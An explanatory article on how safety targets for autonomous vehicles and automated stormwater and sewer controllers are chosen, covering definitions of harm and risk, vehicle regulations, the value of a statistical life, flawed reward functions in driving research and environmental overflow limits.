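# How safety targets for autonomous systems are chosen: human and environmental welfare as the objective

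## Harm, risk and safety targets: the terms explained

A safety target is the level of risk that a system must not exceed, stated as a number or as a comparison with something familiar, such as a human driver. Regulators and engineers have long set safety targets for aircraft and nuclear reactors, and now have to set them for autonomous systems, which are machines that choose actions without a person approving each one. In an automated stormwater network, for example, software opens and closes the valves that determine how much untreated runoff from roofs and roads reaches a river. A self-driving car chooses its speed as it passes a pedestrian at the kerb. Either machine can injure someone or damage something while working as designed, so someone has to decide beforehand how much harm is acceptable.

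The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 defines autonomy in a way that also works well for other machines. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025) quotes the definition's two conditions: equipment rather than a person controls the vehicle, and nobody is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. A stormwater network meets both conditions when its operators have gone home for the night.

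The rule by which such a system picks its actions is its policy. In their survey of the mathematics of controlling these systems, Wang and Chapman (2021), in *Risk-averse autonomous systems*, write a simple policy as a map from states to actions. At time t the system is in some state xₜ, for instance the water level in every basin, or the positions and speeds of the car and the pedestrian. The policy π turns that state into an action, uₜ = π(xₜ), which might be a valve setting or a touch of the brakes. Then comes a disturbance wₜ that the system does not control, such as a cloudburst or a step off the kerb, and the three together produce the next state:

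xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, uₜ, wₜ)

Because of the disturbance, the same policy can end well one time and badly the next. Judging a policy therefore means considering all its possible outcomes and their probabilities. Engineers score those outcomes with a cost function, a formula in which lower numbers are better, and much of the argument about safety targets is about what goes into that formula.

### Harm and risk

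Most technical definitions in this field trace back to ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a short guide for people who draft standards, usually called Guide 51. ISO is the International Organization for Standardization, and IEC is its electrical counterpart. The guide defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, "or damage to property or the environment". A fish kill below a stormwater outfall therefore counts as harm, just as a broken leg does. The definition has included environmental damage since at least the guide's 1999 edition, from which Electropedia's *harm* (2013), an entry in the IEC's online vocabulary, takes almost the same wording.

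The guide's definition includes the environment, but its scope note allows a committee to write a standard that covers only people, people and property, or people, property and the environment.

The same guide defines risk as the "combination of the probability of occurrence of harm and the severity of ...". For the car, the probability depends on how often pedestrians are near enough to hit, how often one steps out while the car is going too fast, and the chance that the car braking or the pedestrian jumping back prevents the injury. Severity depends heavily on speed. For the stormwater network, the probability depends on how much of the year there is something downstream to damage, how often a basin spills, and whether operators can divert the water in time.

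The word "combination" does not specify how probability and severity are combined. Many engineers multiply them to get the average harm to expect. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson lists common technical meanings of "risk" that include this statistical expectation, an unwanted event, the cause of such an event and its probability. Two engineers can therefore agree that a policy is "low risk" when one means that harm is improbable and the other means that average harm is small. These meanings can lead to different conclusions, because an improbable event such as a dam failure can be severe enough to account for most of the average harm.

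A second ISO definition is much broader. ISO's *Risk management* (2018), or ISO 31000, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", and its notes add that the effect can be positive as well as negative. On this definition, arriving late is a risk of a car journey, and so is arriving unexpectedly early. (The wording may change, since ISO's project page for the standard shows a third edition at the committee-draft stage.) The Guide 51 definition is a special case of this one, in which the objective is that nobody gets hurt and the river stays clean, and probability expresses the uncertainty. Nolte and colleagues set out this derivation. Safety targets normally use the narrower meaning, but the broader one makes clear that somebody has to state the objectives before anyone can measure a risk to them.

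### Absolute and relative safety

In everyday English, "safe" means out of danger. Hansson's encyclopedia entry *Safety Engineering* calls this absolute safety, the certainty that no accident or other harm will occur, and contrasts it with relative safety, in which harm is unlikely but possible. According to Hansson, engineering can deliver only relative safety, and confusion between the two is a common cause of misunderstanding between experts and the public.

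Guide 51 treats safety as relative. It defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable", and tolerable risk as the level that people accept in a given context, based on society's current values. Residual risk is the risk that remains after all protective measures, and the guide assumes that every product has some. It advises against using "safe" as an adjective where another word would do. For example, it prefers "protective helmet" to "safety helmet", because a buyer may take "safety helmet" as a promise that it removes all risk.

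The guide is not entirely consistent on this point. When it corrects the public's misunderstanding, it describes "safe" as protected from recognised hazards that are likely to cause harm, which is looser than its formal definition. The formal definition is better because a very unlikely hazard can still be intolerable, for example if it threatens a town's drinking water, and an unrecognised hazard can be just as deadly as a recognised one.

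*Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025), a paper on how to structure the safety argument for an automated vehicle, reports broad consensus among engineers in the field that safety means the absence of unreasonable risk. It also recommends that developers state the residual risk openly, so that nobody expects "zero risk". This relative definition of safety has no content until somebody specifies which risks are unreasonable, and legislators have not always done so.

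### What the rules for automated vehicles actually say

Nolte and colleagues read the UN, European Union, German and UK rules for automated vehicles as of early 2025 to see which idea of safety each one implied. None of the texts explicitly defined both safety and risk.

The UN and EU rules explain risk fairly clearly. Both refer throughout to the absence of unreasonable risk, and both define a risk as unreasonable if it is higher than that of a vehicle under a competent and careful human driver. They also acknowledge residual risk. However, they are vague about the kind of harm. The EU text seems to refer to death and injury to people, while the UN comparison could in principle cover accident statistics, rule violations or even traffic flow.

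German law fared worst. One provision of the regulation on approving and operating autonomous vehicles requires the authorities to revoke a permit if hazards to life and limb "cannot be ruled out". Such hazards can never be ruled out, so on a literal reading the clause bans the vehicles that the regulation exists to permit. The same regulation also contains two weaker standards. One provision requires only that a vehicle not significantly endanger people beyond the general risk typical of local traffic, and an annex requires test evidence that it is safer than human-driven vehicles. The authors concede that other German provisions, which accept that some harm is unavoidable and put human life first, might soften the absolute ones. They could not tell whether a court would agree, and developers have to set braking distances before a court decides.

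The UK Act comes closest to what the authors want. It defines travelling "safely" as travelling "to an acceptably safe standard", which allows for some remaining risk. It also connects safety with traffic infractions and inconvenience to the public, not just injury. But the Act is a framework, and the detailed rules under it did not yet exist at the time of the review.

In June 2026 the UN adopted new rules for automated driving. Under these rules, UN News (2026) reported, manufacturers must demonstrate that their systems pose no unreasonable risk. The version for countries that recognise one another's vehicle approvals is not yet in force; the United Nations (2026) sent it to governments in July with six months for objections. The mixture of absolute and relative language has survived, at least in the January draft. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) quotes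 that draft's requirement that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", and another on what to do "when a collision cannot be avoided". The two are compatible if "cause" means something like "be at fault for". Taken literally, the first requires perfection in at least one respect. The phrase "unreasonable risk" was still under discussion weeks before the vote. *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), a proposal from the engineering body SAE, sought to clarify that a shortfall in performance is an unreasonable risk only if its frequency and severity make it one.

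### Four choices behind every target

Better definitions would help but would not produce a target. To get from "no unreasonable risk" to a valve setting or a speed, someone has to decide which harms count, how to summarise uncertain outcomes, what level of risk is low enough, and who makes these decisions. People often argue about the level of risk when they really disagree about one of the other three questions.

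In *Safe Design*, Hansson (2006) raises the question of which harms count by asking "Safe against what?" Hansson's example is a bridge. Everyone holds its designers responsible if it collapses, but far fewer people hold them responsible if somebody throws an object from it onto a passing boat, though the designers could have made that harder. In the stormwater network, the choice of which harms to count has immediate physical effects. If the cost function counts only flooded streets, the best policy is to release water into the river early and often, however dirty it is, whereas if it counts only pollution, the best policy is to hold water back and risk flooding the streets. For the car, the harms that could be counted include injury to the pedestrian, injury to passengers from hard braking, and damage to other vehicles. Nolte and colleagues discuss a broader proposal by Philip Koopman and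 William Widen to define risk in terms of "loss", which would include harm to animals and wider losses to society. Nolte and colleagues object that the new term mostly moves the complexity elsewhere, and would rather extend "harm" to cover violations of whatever the affected people value, including mobility. The dispute is partly about wording, but both sides want to count more than physical injury to humans.

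Even once the list is settled, a policy can produce a range of outcomes, and a target has to reduce that range to something comparable. Wang and Chapman distinguish approaches based on the average outcome, approaches based on the worst one, and a large group in between that gives extra weight to bad outcomes. In an invented example, one valve policy spills 10 cubic metres in each of a hundred storms, while another spills nothing in ninety-nine storms and 1,000 cubic metres in the last. Both average 10 cubic metres per storm, but a river might absorb the small spills and lose its fish to the big one. Likewise, two ways of driving past pedestrians could cause the same average harm, one through occasional bruises and the other through a very rare death.

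Some possible failures can't be given a probability, which makes risk harder to summarize. In *Safe Design*, Hansson imagines a ship calculated to be practically unsinkable, so that lifeboats would cost over a billion dollars per expected life saved. Hansson argues that a good engineer would fit them anyway, because the calculations may be wrong. That seems right, but it doesn't tell the engineer how many lifeboats to fit when nobody can quantify the possible errors.

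A safety target also has to set a level. For a basin, Wang and Chapman give the example of keeping the water between zero and a height h, so that the basin never overflows; a less strict target would allow overflow in some small fraction of storms. For the car, the level is usually set in law by comparison with a competent and careful human driver. Guide 51 lists considerations that can determine a tolerable level, including society's values, cost-effectiveness and a balance between ideal safety and what is achievable, but gives no formula for weighing them. Under the guide, the level also needs review, particularly when new technology makes further improvement affordable, so a target that was reasonable for one generation of sensors may be too lax for the next.

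Someone must have the authority to choose a safety target. In the UK, the Act makes a government minister responsible for setting out the principles that determine what is acceptably safe. Under the UN rules, manufacturers do much of this work. Proposed guidance recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* calls for them to explain how they determine and apply the comparison with a human driver, but does not specify a preferred method. American law also defines vehicle safety through "unreasonable risk", but Consumer Reports (2026) notes that findings of unreasonable risk there arise mainly through the regulator's powers over defects and non-compliance. For a stormwater network, the choice may be less visible. A regulator can limit discharges to the river, but if nobody has specified how to weigh a flooded basement against a polluted reach of river, the engineer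 who writes the cost function will decide by setting the weight for each.

### Why the target is not zero

Zero harm has a respectable record as a long-term goal, but it does not work as a condition for letting an autonomous system operate. The Swedish Parliament adopted Vision Zero in 1997, with the long-term goal that traffic should kill or seriously injure nobody. Road deaths in Sweden fell from 541 that year to 221 in 2019. Vision Zero guides improvements to roads that are already open, and traffic never had to meet the goal before people were allowed to drive.

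One reason is that designers cannot foresee every situation. Nolte and colleagues point out that automated vehicles, for example, work in a practically open world. Designing for the worst case does not solve this problem. Wang and Chapman note that the worst-case approach, which has had great success in aerospace, suits problems where engineers can reliably bound the disturbances and where the resulting policy is not too cautious to use. Rainfall has no obvious upper bound, and a large enough storm will overflow a basin of any size.

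The other reason is that too much caution makes a car less useful. A car that crawled past every pedestrian and stopped whenever one looked towards the road would hurt very few people, but it would be nearly useless as transport. This is why Nolte and colleagues treat mobility as something developers have to balance against physical wellbeing. A developer could also reduce the harm the car causes to zero by never putting it on the road, but its would-be passengers would then travel some other way, with whatever risk that involves.

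The stormwater network does not have even that option. Rain falls whether or not the valves move, and in a heavy enough storm every valve setting does some harm. Closing a valve to protect the river keeps water in the basin, from which it may reach the streets. Holding water longer can improve its quality, as Wang and Chapman mention, but it leaves less room for the next storm.

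## Measuring harm to people in a form a machine can weigh

To weigh a pedestrian's broken leg against a passenger's whiplash, or either injury against thirty seconds of delay, a car's cost function needs a number for each on the same scale. Governments have produced such numbers for decades, mostly to decide which roads to rebuild and which safety rules to pass. Engineers can use these estimates, which are less precise than their decimal places suggest.

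### Counts and injury scales

The simplest measure is a count of deaths and injuries. The Department for Transport's *Reported road casualties Great Britain, annual report* (2025) lists 1,602 deaths, 27,865 serious injuries and 98,805 slight injuries on British roads in 2024. Whether roads seem to be getting safer can depend on which count is used. In 2025 deaths fell by 4% while the number of people killed or seriously injured rose by 1.5%, according to Highways Magazine's *Official figures show patchy progress*. Counts of minor injuries are also unreliable, because people don't have to report every injury to the police.

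A severity scale combines the counts by giving each grade of injury a weight. The Office of Rail and Road, Britain's rail regulator, does this with an index of "fatalities and weighted injuries", described in its *Health and safety across railway sector*. For roads, the UK government's *A valuation of road accidents and casualties in Great Britain* sets costs that make one death equivalent to about 9 serious injuries or 115 slight ones. With those weights, the 2024 casualties are equivalent to about 5,600 deaths. Serious injuries contribute 56% of that total and deaths only 29%, so a car designed only to prevent deaths would ignore most of the harm.

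### Life years and quality of life

Counting deaths gives the death of an 80-year-old the same weight as that of an 8-year-old, while measures based on years of life give the child's death more weight because more years are lost. The most common of these measures is the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY. One QALY is a year in full health, and a year in poorer health counts as a fraction. Suppose a crash leaves a 30-year-old with an injury that lowers their quality of life from 1 to 0.8 for 50 years. The loss is 50 × 0.2 = 10 QALYs, the same as the death of somebody who had ten healthy years left.

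Switching to life years would change a car's priorities by giving less weight to the deaths of older people. People aged 70 and over accounted for 22% of British road deaths in 2024 but 8% of casualties. Regulators have found it hard to defend any weighting by age. In February 2026, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (2026) withdrew its 2024 guidance on valuing life, citing flaws in the evidence and the appearance of inflated benefits. The guidance had valued children's lives at twice the adult rate, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the decision, *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth*.

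QALYs also depend on somebody's rating of other people's lives. The Regulatory Policy Committee's *How should government choose between different life saving policy options* (2025) points out that these ratings often come from surveys or models rather than individual preferences, and that they can miss gains in dignity or independence. UK government appraisals valued a QALY at £70,000, while NICE, which advises the health service in England on which treatments to fund, generally used £20,000 to £30,000. Wailoo (2024) explains in *A guide to calculating burden of illness for NICE Evaluations* that NICE also gives QALYs extra weight for very severe conditions.

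### The value of a statistical life

To compare injuries with delays and repair bills as well as with each other, governments convert them into money. The conversion starts from small risks. Suppose 100,000 people each face a 1-in-100,000 risk of dying at a junction this year, and each would pay $130 for a barrier that removes it. Together they would pay

100,000 × $130 = $13 million

and the barrier would prevent 100,000 × 1/100,000 = 1 expected death. The value of a statistical life (VSL) for this group is therefore $13 million. Dividing one person's payment by the reduction in that person's risk gives the same answer:

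VSL = $130 ÷ 0.00001 = $13 million

The death is only an expected value. If the risks are independent, there is a 37% chance that nobody would have died even without the barrier. The people in the group also haven't put a price on their own certain death. Somebody who would pay $130 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk usually could not pay $1.3 million to remove a 1-in-10 risk, although the formula values both reductions at the same rate per unit of risk.

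The US Department of Transportation values a statistical life at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, according to its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), a page it revised in March 2026. The department reached this figure by raising the $9.1 million in its *Revised Departmental Guidance 2013* (2013) in line with prices and real incomes. The 2013 figure came from studies of wages. Riskier jobs tend to pay more, and if workers accept an extra $900 a year for an extra 1-in-10,000 risk of death, their choices imply a value of $9 million. In the 2013 guidance, the department also told analysts to repeat their calculations with values of $5.2 million and $12.9 million. Scaled up in proportion, that range would now be about $8 million to $20 million. The department's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) provides for comparable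 values for injuries.

The UK builds its road values from three parts. These are the published figures for each casualty, in 2012 prices:

| | Death | Serious injury | Slight injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost output | £585,716 | £22,566 | £2,385 |
| Medical and ambulance | £1,006 | £13,671 | £1,012 |
| Human costs | £1,117,101 | £155,226 | £11,363 |
| Total | £1,703,823 | £191,463 | £14,760 |

Human costs cover pain, grief and lost enjoyment of life. Researchers estimated them by asking people what they would pay for small reductions in risk. The medical row shows that a death costs the health service a little less than a slight injury does, so a cost function based only on medical bills would score the two almost equally.

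The Department for Transport raises the values every year for inflation and economic growth (Jones-Lee and Spackman, 2013), and the UK government's *TAG data book* lists the current ones. But these increases do not update the survey answers on which the values are based. In *A scoping study on the valuation of risks to life and health*, Chilton, Jones-Lee and colleagues (2020) found that the UK's value for preventing a death rested on a very small survey from the 1990s. The London Economic reported that one critic, Philip Thomas, put the sample at 167 people and proposed a different method that gave £8.59 million, when the official figure was about £1.8 million. In *Improving Our Understanding of Cost of Injuries on the Road*, the transport research company TRL adds that the calculation is inconsistent because it uses net output for deaths and gross output for injuries.

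A new survey would still face the problem that few people know what a 1-in-100,000 risk is worth to them. Chilton and colleagues recommend splitting the question into two easier steps. A respondent might first say what they would pay to avoid a broken leg, and then what risk of death they would accept from a treatment that would otherwise cure it immediately. Answers of £2,000 and 1 in 1,000 imply a value of £2 million for preventing one death. If the second answer is 1 in 500 instead, the value halves. Chilton and colleagues acknowledge the concern that chaining the answers magnifies the imprecision in people's preferences. In the studies they reviewed, estimates of the value of one year of life ranged from £216 to £230,113.

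Once an engineer has a dollar value for a statistical life, applying it takes only arithmetic. Suppose slowing down beside a pedestrian cuts the chance of killing them by 1 in 100 million. At $14.2 million per statistical life, that reduction is worth 14 cents. If the passengers value the two seconds they lose at one cent, the car should slow down, and the same would be true for any reduction larger than about 1 in 1.4 billion. Counting injuries would strengthen the case for slowing down.

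### The argument for one common unit

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, suggest scoring a self-driving car's behaviour entirely in money, as the expected change in net profit across everyone affected. All the terms would then be in the same unit, so designers could add them without inventing weights. The general argument for a common unit goes like this:

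1. Any system that acts trades some harm against something else. A car that passes a pedestrian at any speed is buying time with a small risk.
2. If its choices are consistent, they imply a rate of exchange between harm and everything else, whether or not anybody wrote one down.
3. Rates that differ between decisions waste lives. If one safety measure costs $20 million per death prevented and another costs $1 million, moving money from the first to the second prevents more deaths.
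4. People outside the engineering team can only challenge a rate that they can see.
5. Money is the unit with the most evidence about how people themselves trade small risks against other things.
6. The cost function should therefore express harm to people in money.

The fourth premise is the hardest to reject, because leaving a harm out of the formula gives it a value of zero. *The Green Book (2026)* (2026), the UK government's manual for appraising public spending, makes this point about human safety.

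Some people would reject the second premise because they think no saving of time can justify any added risk of death. Taken literally, that view rules out driving. A more moderate version sets a fixed limit on risk and allows trading risk for time only below it, although such a limit also implies a price. The fifth premise is true, but the estimates vary so widely that it supports using money as the unit more than it supports any particular amount.

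### Wealth, consent and the worth of a life

How much people will pay for safety depends on how much money they have. If half of the 100,000 people at the junction would pay $65 and the other half $195, the average is still $130, but calculating the values separately gives $6.5 million for the first half and $19.5 million for the second. A car that used separate values would slow down more for the rich. The usual response is to apply one average to everybody, and the UK government bases its values on averages from representative samples. This removes the discrimination within a country but not between countries, because a national average rises with national income. No survey of willingness to pay could justify using one average in place of what each person would pay. Officials who do this should state that they are relying on a moral principle of equal treatment.

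The UK government also lets analysts give more weight to money going to poorer households. Its formula uses an exponent of 1.3, so a pound counts about two and a half times as much for a household on half the median income as for one on the median. This weighting accounts for who bears the cost of safety but doesn't change the value of preventing a death.

Consent is a harder problem. A worker who takes a dangerous job for higher pay has, in some sense, agreed to the risk, while a pedestrian has neither agreed to it nor been compensated. Defenders of the method answer that no option has everyone's consent, since a slower car delays its passengers and a ban leaves pedestrians among human drivers. That is a good answer to anyone who demands unanimous agreement, but it does not settle whether to measure what pedestrians would pay to remove the risk or what they would demand to accept it. People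 commonly demand more to accept a new risk than they would pay to remove an existing one. If pedestrians start with a right not to be endangered, the higher figure is the better measure.

Others object that lives are not exchangeable, either for money or for one another. The Green Book replies that its figure "is not the value of a life" but the value of a small change in risk, and that its values are not meant for emergencies or rescues. A car's driving policy covers millions of encounters with pedestrians, and the method suits nearly all of them because the risks are tiny. But in the last second before a likely collision, the risk to one person may be 1 in 2. The formula would value that risk at $7.1 million, a figure that neither wage data nor survey answers support. An engineer can reasonably use the value of a statistical life to choose ordinary speeds and following distances, but needs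 another rule for that last second.

### Welfare and the proxies for it

Welfare is how well people's lives go, and no sensor detects it. A car can measure how hard it brakes, how close it comes to other people and where it sits in its lane. *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (Suryana, Calvert and colleagues, 2025) describes how the UN's models of a competent and careful driver include measures of this kind. One is time headway, the time a car needs to cover the gap to the vehicle ahead. Another is time-to-collision, the gap divided by the speed at which it is closing. A car travelling at 20 metres per second, 30 metres behind a vehicle travelling at 15, has a headway of 1.5 seconds and a time-to-collision of 6 seconds. Both numbers are the same whether the vehicle ahead is a lorry or a motorcycle, though a crash would injure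 the motorcyclist much more severely than the lorry driver.

Suryana and colleagues also asked 18 experts what an automated vehicle should take into account when it plans a manoeuvre. In one scenario, the car comes up behind a slower cyclist on a road where double yellow lines forbid crossing into the empty opposite lane. Its passenger will arrive on time for an important meeting if the car keeps up its speed. The experts consistently put safety first, but they were flexible about the traffic rule and also considered comfort, efficiency and public acceptance. The researchers sorted the answers into 13 categories of reasons. They recruited the experts partly through their own contacts, so the result is better evidence of how many considerations matter than of how the public would rank them.

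Engineers use proxies because the outcomes that matter most are rare. British roads have 4.7 deaths per billion vehicle miles, or one every 213 million miles, so engineers could run a test fleet for years and learn little from deaths. Catastrophic rail accidents are also rare, and the Office of Rail and Road supplements its injury index with models that track the precursors of such accidents.

A proxy that works as evidence can fail as an objective. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on training cars by reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to maximise a score. The formula for the score, called a reward function, is a cost function with the sign reversed. At least 13 of the 19 rewarded good outcomes and also habits of good driving, such as keeping to the centre of the lane, steering straight or not changing lanes. A penalty for changing lanes also discourages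 a car from moving over to give an erratic pedestrian more room. One of the 13 teams reported that its car failed to find the best racing line partly because it always tried to stay in the middle of the track.

This is an instance of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Knox and colleagues distinguish this problem from ordinary trade-offs. Fuel cost is a real component of welfare, so using a little more fuel to avoid a crash can make people better off, and a correctly weighted formula will allow it. Distance from the centre of the lane has no value of its own, so giving up safety to reduce it gains nothing. Penalising braking force is partly justified, because hard braking is unpleasant for passengers, but too heavy a penalty will discourage emergency stops.

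### The crash rates that published reward functions accept

Knox and colleagues also tested how much crashing these reward functions would allow. They examined ten of the publications closely, wrote to the researchers for missing details, and had enough information to do the calculation for nine. They used each reward function to score three imaginary drives: one in which the car reaches its destination, one in which it crashes halfway there, and one in which it never leaves its parking space.

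Seven of the nine functions scored sending a car to a certain crash higher than leaving it parked, though anyone would rather leave it parked.

For the remaining two, the researchers looked for the point at which driving and staying parked scored equally. If p is the probability that a trip succeeds, that point satisfies

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

where G is the total score of a drive. At that point there are p/(1 − p) successful trips for every crash, and the crashed trip covers half the route, so

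kilometres per crash = (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × route length

If success on a 10-kilometre route scores 100, staying parked scores 0 and a crash scores −900, then driving and staying parked have the same expected score when p, the probability of success, is 0.9. At that point there are nine successful trips per crash, or one crash every 95 kilometres. Although a score of −900 may look severe, a designer who wanted to require 500,000 kilometres between crashes would have to set the crash score at about −5 million.

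The researchers compared the results with estimates for American drivers aged 16 and 17, who may legally drive sober but not drunk. None of the nine functions required a car to drive more safely than a drunk teenager, and the strictest would have allowed a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as a drunk teenager.

The comparison is rough because the researchers estimated the drunk teenager's crash rate by multiplying the sober rate by 37, they counted crashes without grading them by severity, and one of the nine functions was for a racing video game. The functions also came from research projects, not from cars on sale. Even so, only an enormous error could account for a 2,000-fold gap. One defence of low penalties is that a system trained with a realistic one may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that designers can start with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as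 the driving improves. None of the designers appears to have started from an acceptable crash rate. All eight teams that described their process had adjusted the formula by trial and error until the car drove satisfactorily.

Pricing harm in money would correct the worst of these errors but would not produce a safety target. Suppose a 10-kilometre trip is worth $20 to the passenger, and that only deaths count, at $14.2 million each. Driving then scores higher than staying parked as long as the car kills fewer than one person per 710,000 trips, or 7.1 million kilometres. That limit is nearly 50 times the present British death rate. A car using this formula would still drive more safely than that wherever extra safety cost little, but the formula alone would not stop it from operating at that rate.

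The American value of a statistical life has risen 22% from the $11.6 million that Knox and colleagues quoted, but three years after their paper, *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) still found too little emphasis on the design of reward functions for driving. It made the same criticism of objective functions in modular driving systems, so switching away from reinforcement learning does not remove the problem.

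## Measuring and limiting harm to the environment

Harm to the environment is harder to put into a cost function than harm to people, because people disagree about who or what suffers it. Pollution in a river may matter because people drink the water and swim in it, because the animals in it suffer, or because a healthy river is valuable even if nobody visits it.

Safety standards for cars differ on whether harm includes damage to the environment. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) compares the definitions in several standards. ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions in road vehicles, counts only physical injury to people as harm. UL 4600, which is written for autonomous vehicles, also counts damage to property or the environment and the injury or death of animals. A self-driving car that runs over a dog has done harm under UL 4600 but not under ISO 26262.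 Neither definition specifies how hard the car should brake for the dog when sudden braking might injure a passenger.

### What environmental welfare means

If environmental welfare means benefits to people, a stormwater network should minimise the loss of those benefits. Besides clean water, the benefits Wang and Chapman mention are irrigation for urban plants and stored water for generating electricity. On this reading, sewage does a lot of harm if it reaches a bathing beach in August but very little if it reaches a fenced-off stream in January, even if it kills every fish there.

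The philosopher Peter Singer argues in *Animal Liberation* (1975) that any creature able to suffer has interests, and that similar interests deserve equal weight whatever the species. An operator who accepted this would minimise the suffering and early deaths of animals. They would have to protect the fish in the fenced-off stream, but also consider invasive carp and sewer rats, which many conservationists would like removed.

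The American ecologist Aldo Leopold proposed a different test in *A Sand County Almanac* (1949). He held that an action is right when it tends to preserve the integrity, stability and beauty of the living community. A network designed to pass this test should change the river's flow, chemistry and mix of species as little as possible. Individual animals matter less, and a spring flood that drowns some of them may help keep the river healthy.

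Engineers on the outskirts of Melbourne are building a water network to protect platypuses. According to Melbourne Water's *Tech-driven flows secure future for Melbourne’s platypus* (2026), low summer flows in Monbulk Creek leave the animals with less food, and sudden high flows in spring and summer threaten the young in their burrows. The network will eventually link up to 300 rainwater tanks with three lakes. It will release water in dry periods and empty the tanks before heavy rain so they can catch the runoff. Engineers were still laying pipes in May 2026, so nobody knows yet whether the platypuses will benefit.

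In *Ecologically-informed stormwater control to protect peri-urban platypus habitat*, Russell, Fletcher and Miller (2026) chose four features to measure how well the creek suits platypuses: the area under water, water deep enough to swim in, pools, and large pieces of wood. They surveyed the creek, modelled how water moves through eight stretches of it, and drew curves showing the habitat each flow rate provides. They then used the curves to set objectives for releasing water from the tanks and lakes.

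The curves measure habitat, so they fit Leopold's reading better than Singer's. For example, a November release that kept the pools deep but drowned two young platypuses in a burrow would raise the habitat score. Someone who cares about individual platypuses would want a separate penalty for fast rises in flow during the breeding season.

### Volume, pollution and what the sensors miss

Most sewer controllers use a much cruder measure, the volume of water that escapes. Overflows are worst in combined sewers, where one pipe carries both sewage and rainwater, and the mixture spills into rivers when the pipe is full. da Silva Gesser, Voos and colleagues (2024), in *A review of pollution-based real-time modelling and control for sewage systems*, found that automated control usually ignores how much pollution the water contains. One reason is that water-quality sensors are expensive to maintain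 in the harsh conditions of a sewer. *From Rule-based to Agentic* (2026) describes a newer controller made of language-model agents, but it still works from rainfall records and from measurements of flow and water level at 13 points. Those readings can indicate how much sewage is escaping but not how dirty it is.

Volume can also be an indirect measure of harm. *On Exponential Utility and Conditional Value-at-Risk as Risk-Averse Performance Criteria* (2021) studies controllers that guard against the worst storms. The controllers try to limit the volume of stormwater that two tanks send into a combined sewer during a four-hour storm, which is used as a proxy for the social and ecological effects of overflows. But water that enters the sewer may never overflow, and if it does, the effect depends on what the water contains and on the state of the river.

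An index of pollutants comes closer. da Silva Gesser and colleagues describe one that adds up six pollutants, each with its own weight:

C = β₁C₁ + β₂C₂ + … + β₆C₆

Here C₁ to C₆ are the concentrations of suspended solids, nitrogen, phosphorus and so on, and the weights β₁ to β₆ set how much each one counts. Multiplying C by the rate of overflow and adding up over the storm gives a weighted mass of pollution, so a small dirty spill can score worse than a large dilute one. Choosing the weights means choosing between the interpretations of environmental welfare. Someone worried about fish would give a high weight to biochemical oxygen demand (BOD), the oxygen that microbes use up as they break down the waste, because fish suffocate when too little oxygen is left in the water. Swimmers would care most about bacteria, which are not among the six pollutants measured.

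In *Convex Pollution Control of Wastewater Treatment Systems*, Taylor (2025) simulated a controller whose cost function has separate terms for flooding, overflow volume, the mass of pollutants leaving the treatment plants, and breaches of legal concentration limits. It released about 15% less pollutant mass than a conventional volume-based controller while treating nearly the same volume. It did this by spreading the flow more evenly across the plants and over time, which helped the plants' microbes break down more of the waste.

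The term for breaches counts only the amount above the limit. If the limit for BOD is 25 milligrams per litre, water at 24 and water at 5 both score zero. If the cost function had no other term for pollution, doing better than the law requires would not improve the controller's score, which is why Taylor's term for total mass matters.

### Limits on sewer overflows in America and Europe

In 1994 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued a policy on overflows from combined sewers. Congress gave it legal force in December 2000. As the EPA explains, every later permit, order or decree under the Clean Water Act for these discharges has to conform to it. A town can show that its plan is adequate by proving that the river will meet its water-quality standards. Alternatively, regulators may presume that the plan is adequate if it meets any one of three limits:

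- no more than four overflow events a year on average, although the regulator may allow two more;
- capture or elimination of at least 85% of the volume of combined sewage that the system collects during rain and snow, as an annual average;
- removal of at least the mass of harmful pollutants that capturing this 85% would remove.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/3019* (2024), which replaced its older law on urban wastewater, uses a measure of pollution instead. Overflows should contain no more than 2% of the pollution load that a town's sewers collect in a year, calculated for dry weather. The directive defines one "population equivalent" as 60 grams of BOD per day. A town that collects 100,000 of these units every day therefore collects

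100,000 × 60 g × 365 = 2,190 tonnes

of BOD a year, and its overflows should contain no more than about 44 tonnes. Towns of that size have until the end of 2039 to meet the objective, and some smaller ones have until 2045. The directive calls the objective "indicative" and "non-binding", so although it measures the harm better than an event count does, it has less legal force than an American permit.

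The EU's 2% is a share of the pollution that a town produces in a year, and the 15% that may escape under the American volume limit is a share of the water in its sewers while it rains, so the two should not be compared.

The choice of measure can reverse the ranking of two controllers. Suppose the town above has ten heavy storms a year. Controller A releases some diluted water towards the end of each storm, which leaves room in the tanks for the start of the next one. Controller B is set to limit overflow events to four a year. It holds back all the water from the six smaller storms, so its tanks are still partly full when the four larger ones arrive. The dirtiest water, which the rain flushes out of streets and pipes at the start of a storm, then goes straight into the river.

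| | Controller A | Controller B |
|---|---|---|
| Overflow events per year | 10 | 4 |
| Volume per event | 30,000 m³ | 75,000 m³ |
| Total volume | 300,000 m³ | 300,000 m³ |
| Average BOD | 60 g/m³ | 200 g/m³ |
| BOD discharged | 18 tonnes | 60 tonnes |
| Share of annual load | 0.8% | 2.7% |

Controller B meets the limit of four events but discharges more than three times as much pollution as controller A. If the storms send 3 million cubic metres through the sewers, both controllers capture 90% of the volume and pass the 85% test, so the load limit is the only one of the three measures on which A does better.

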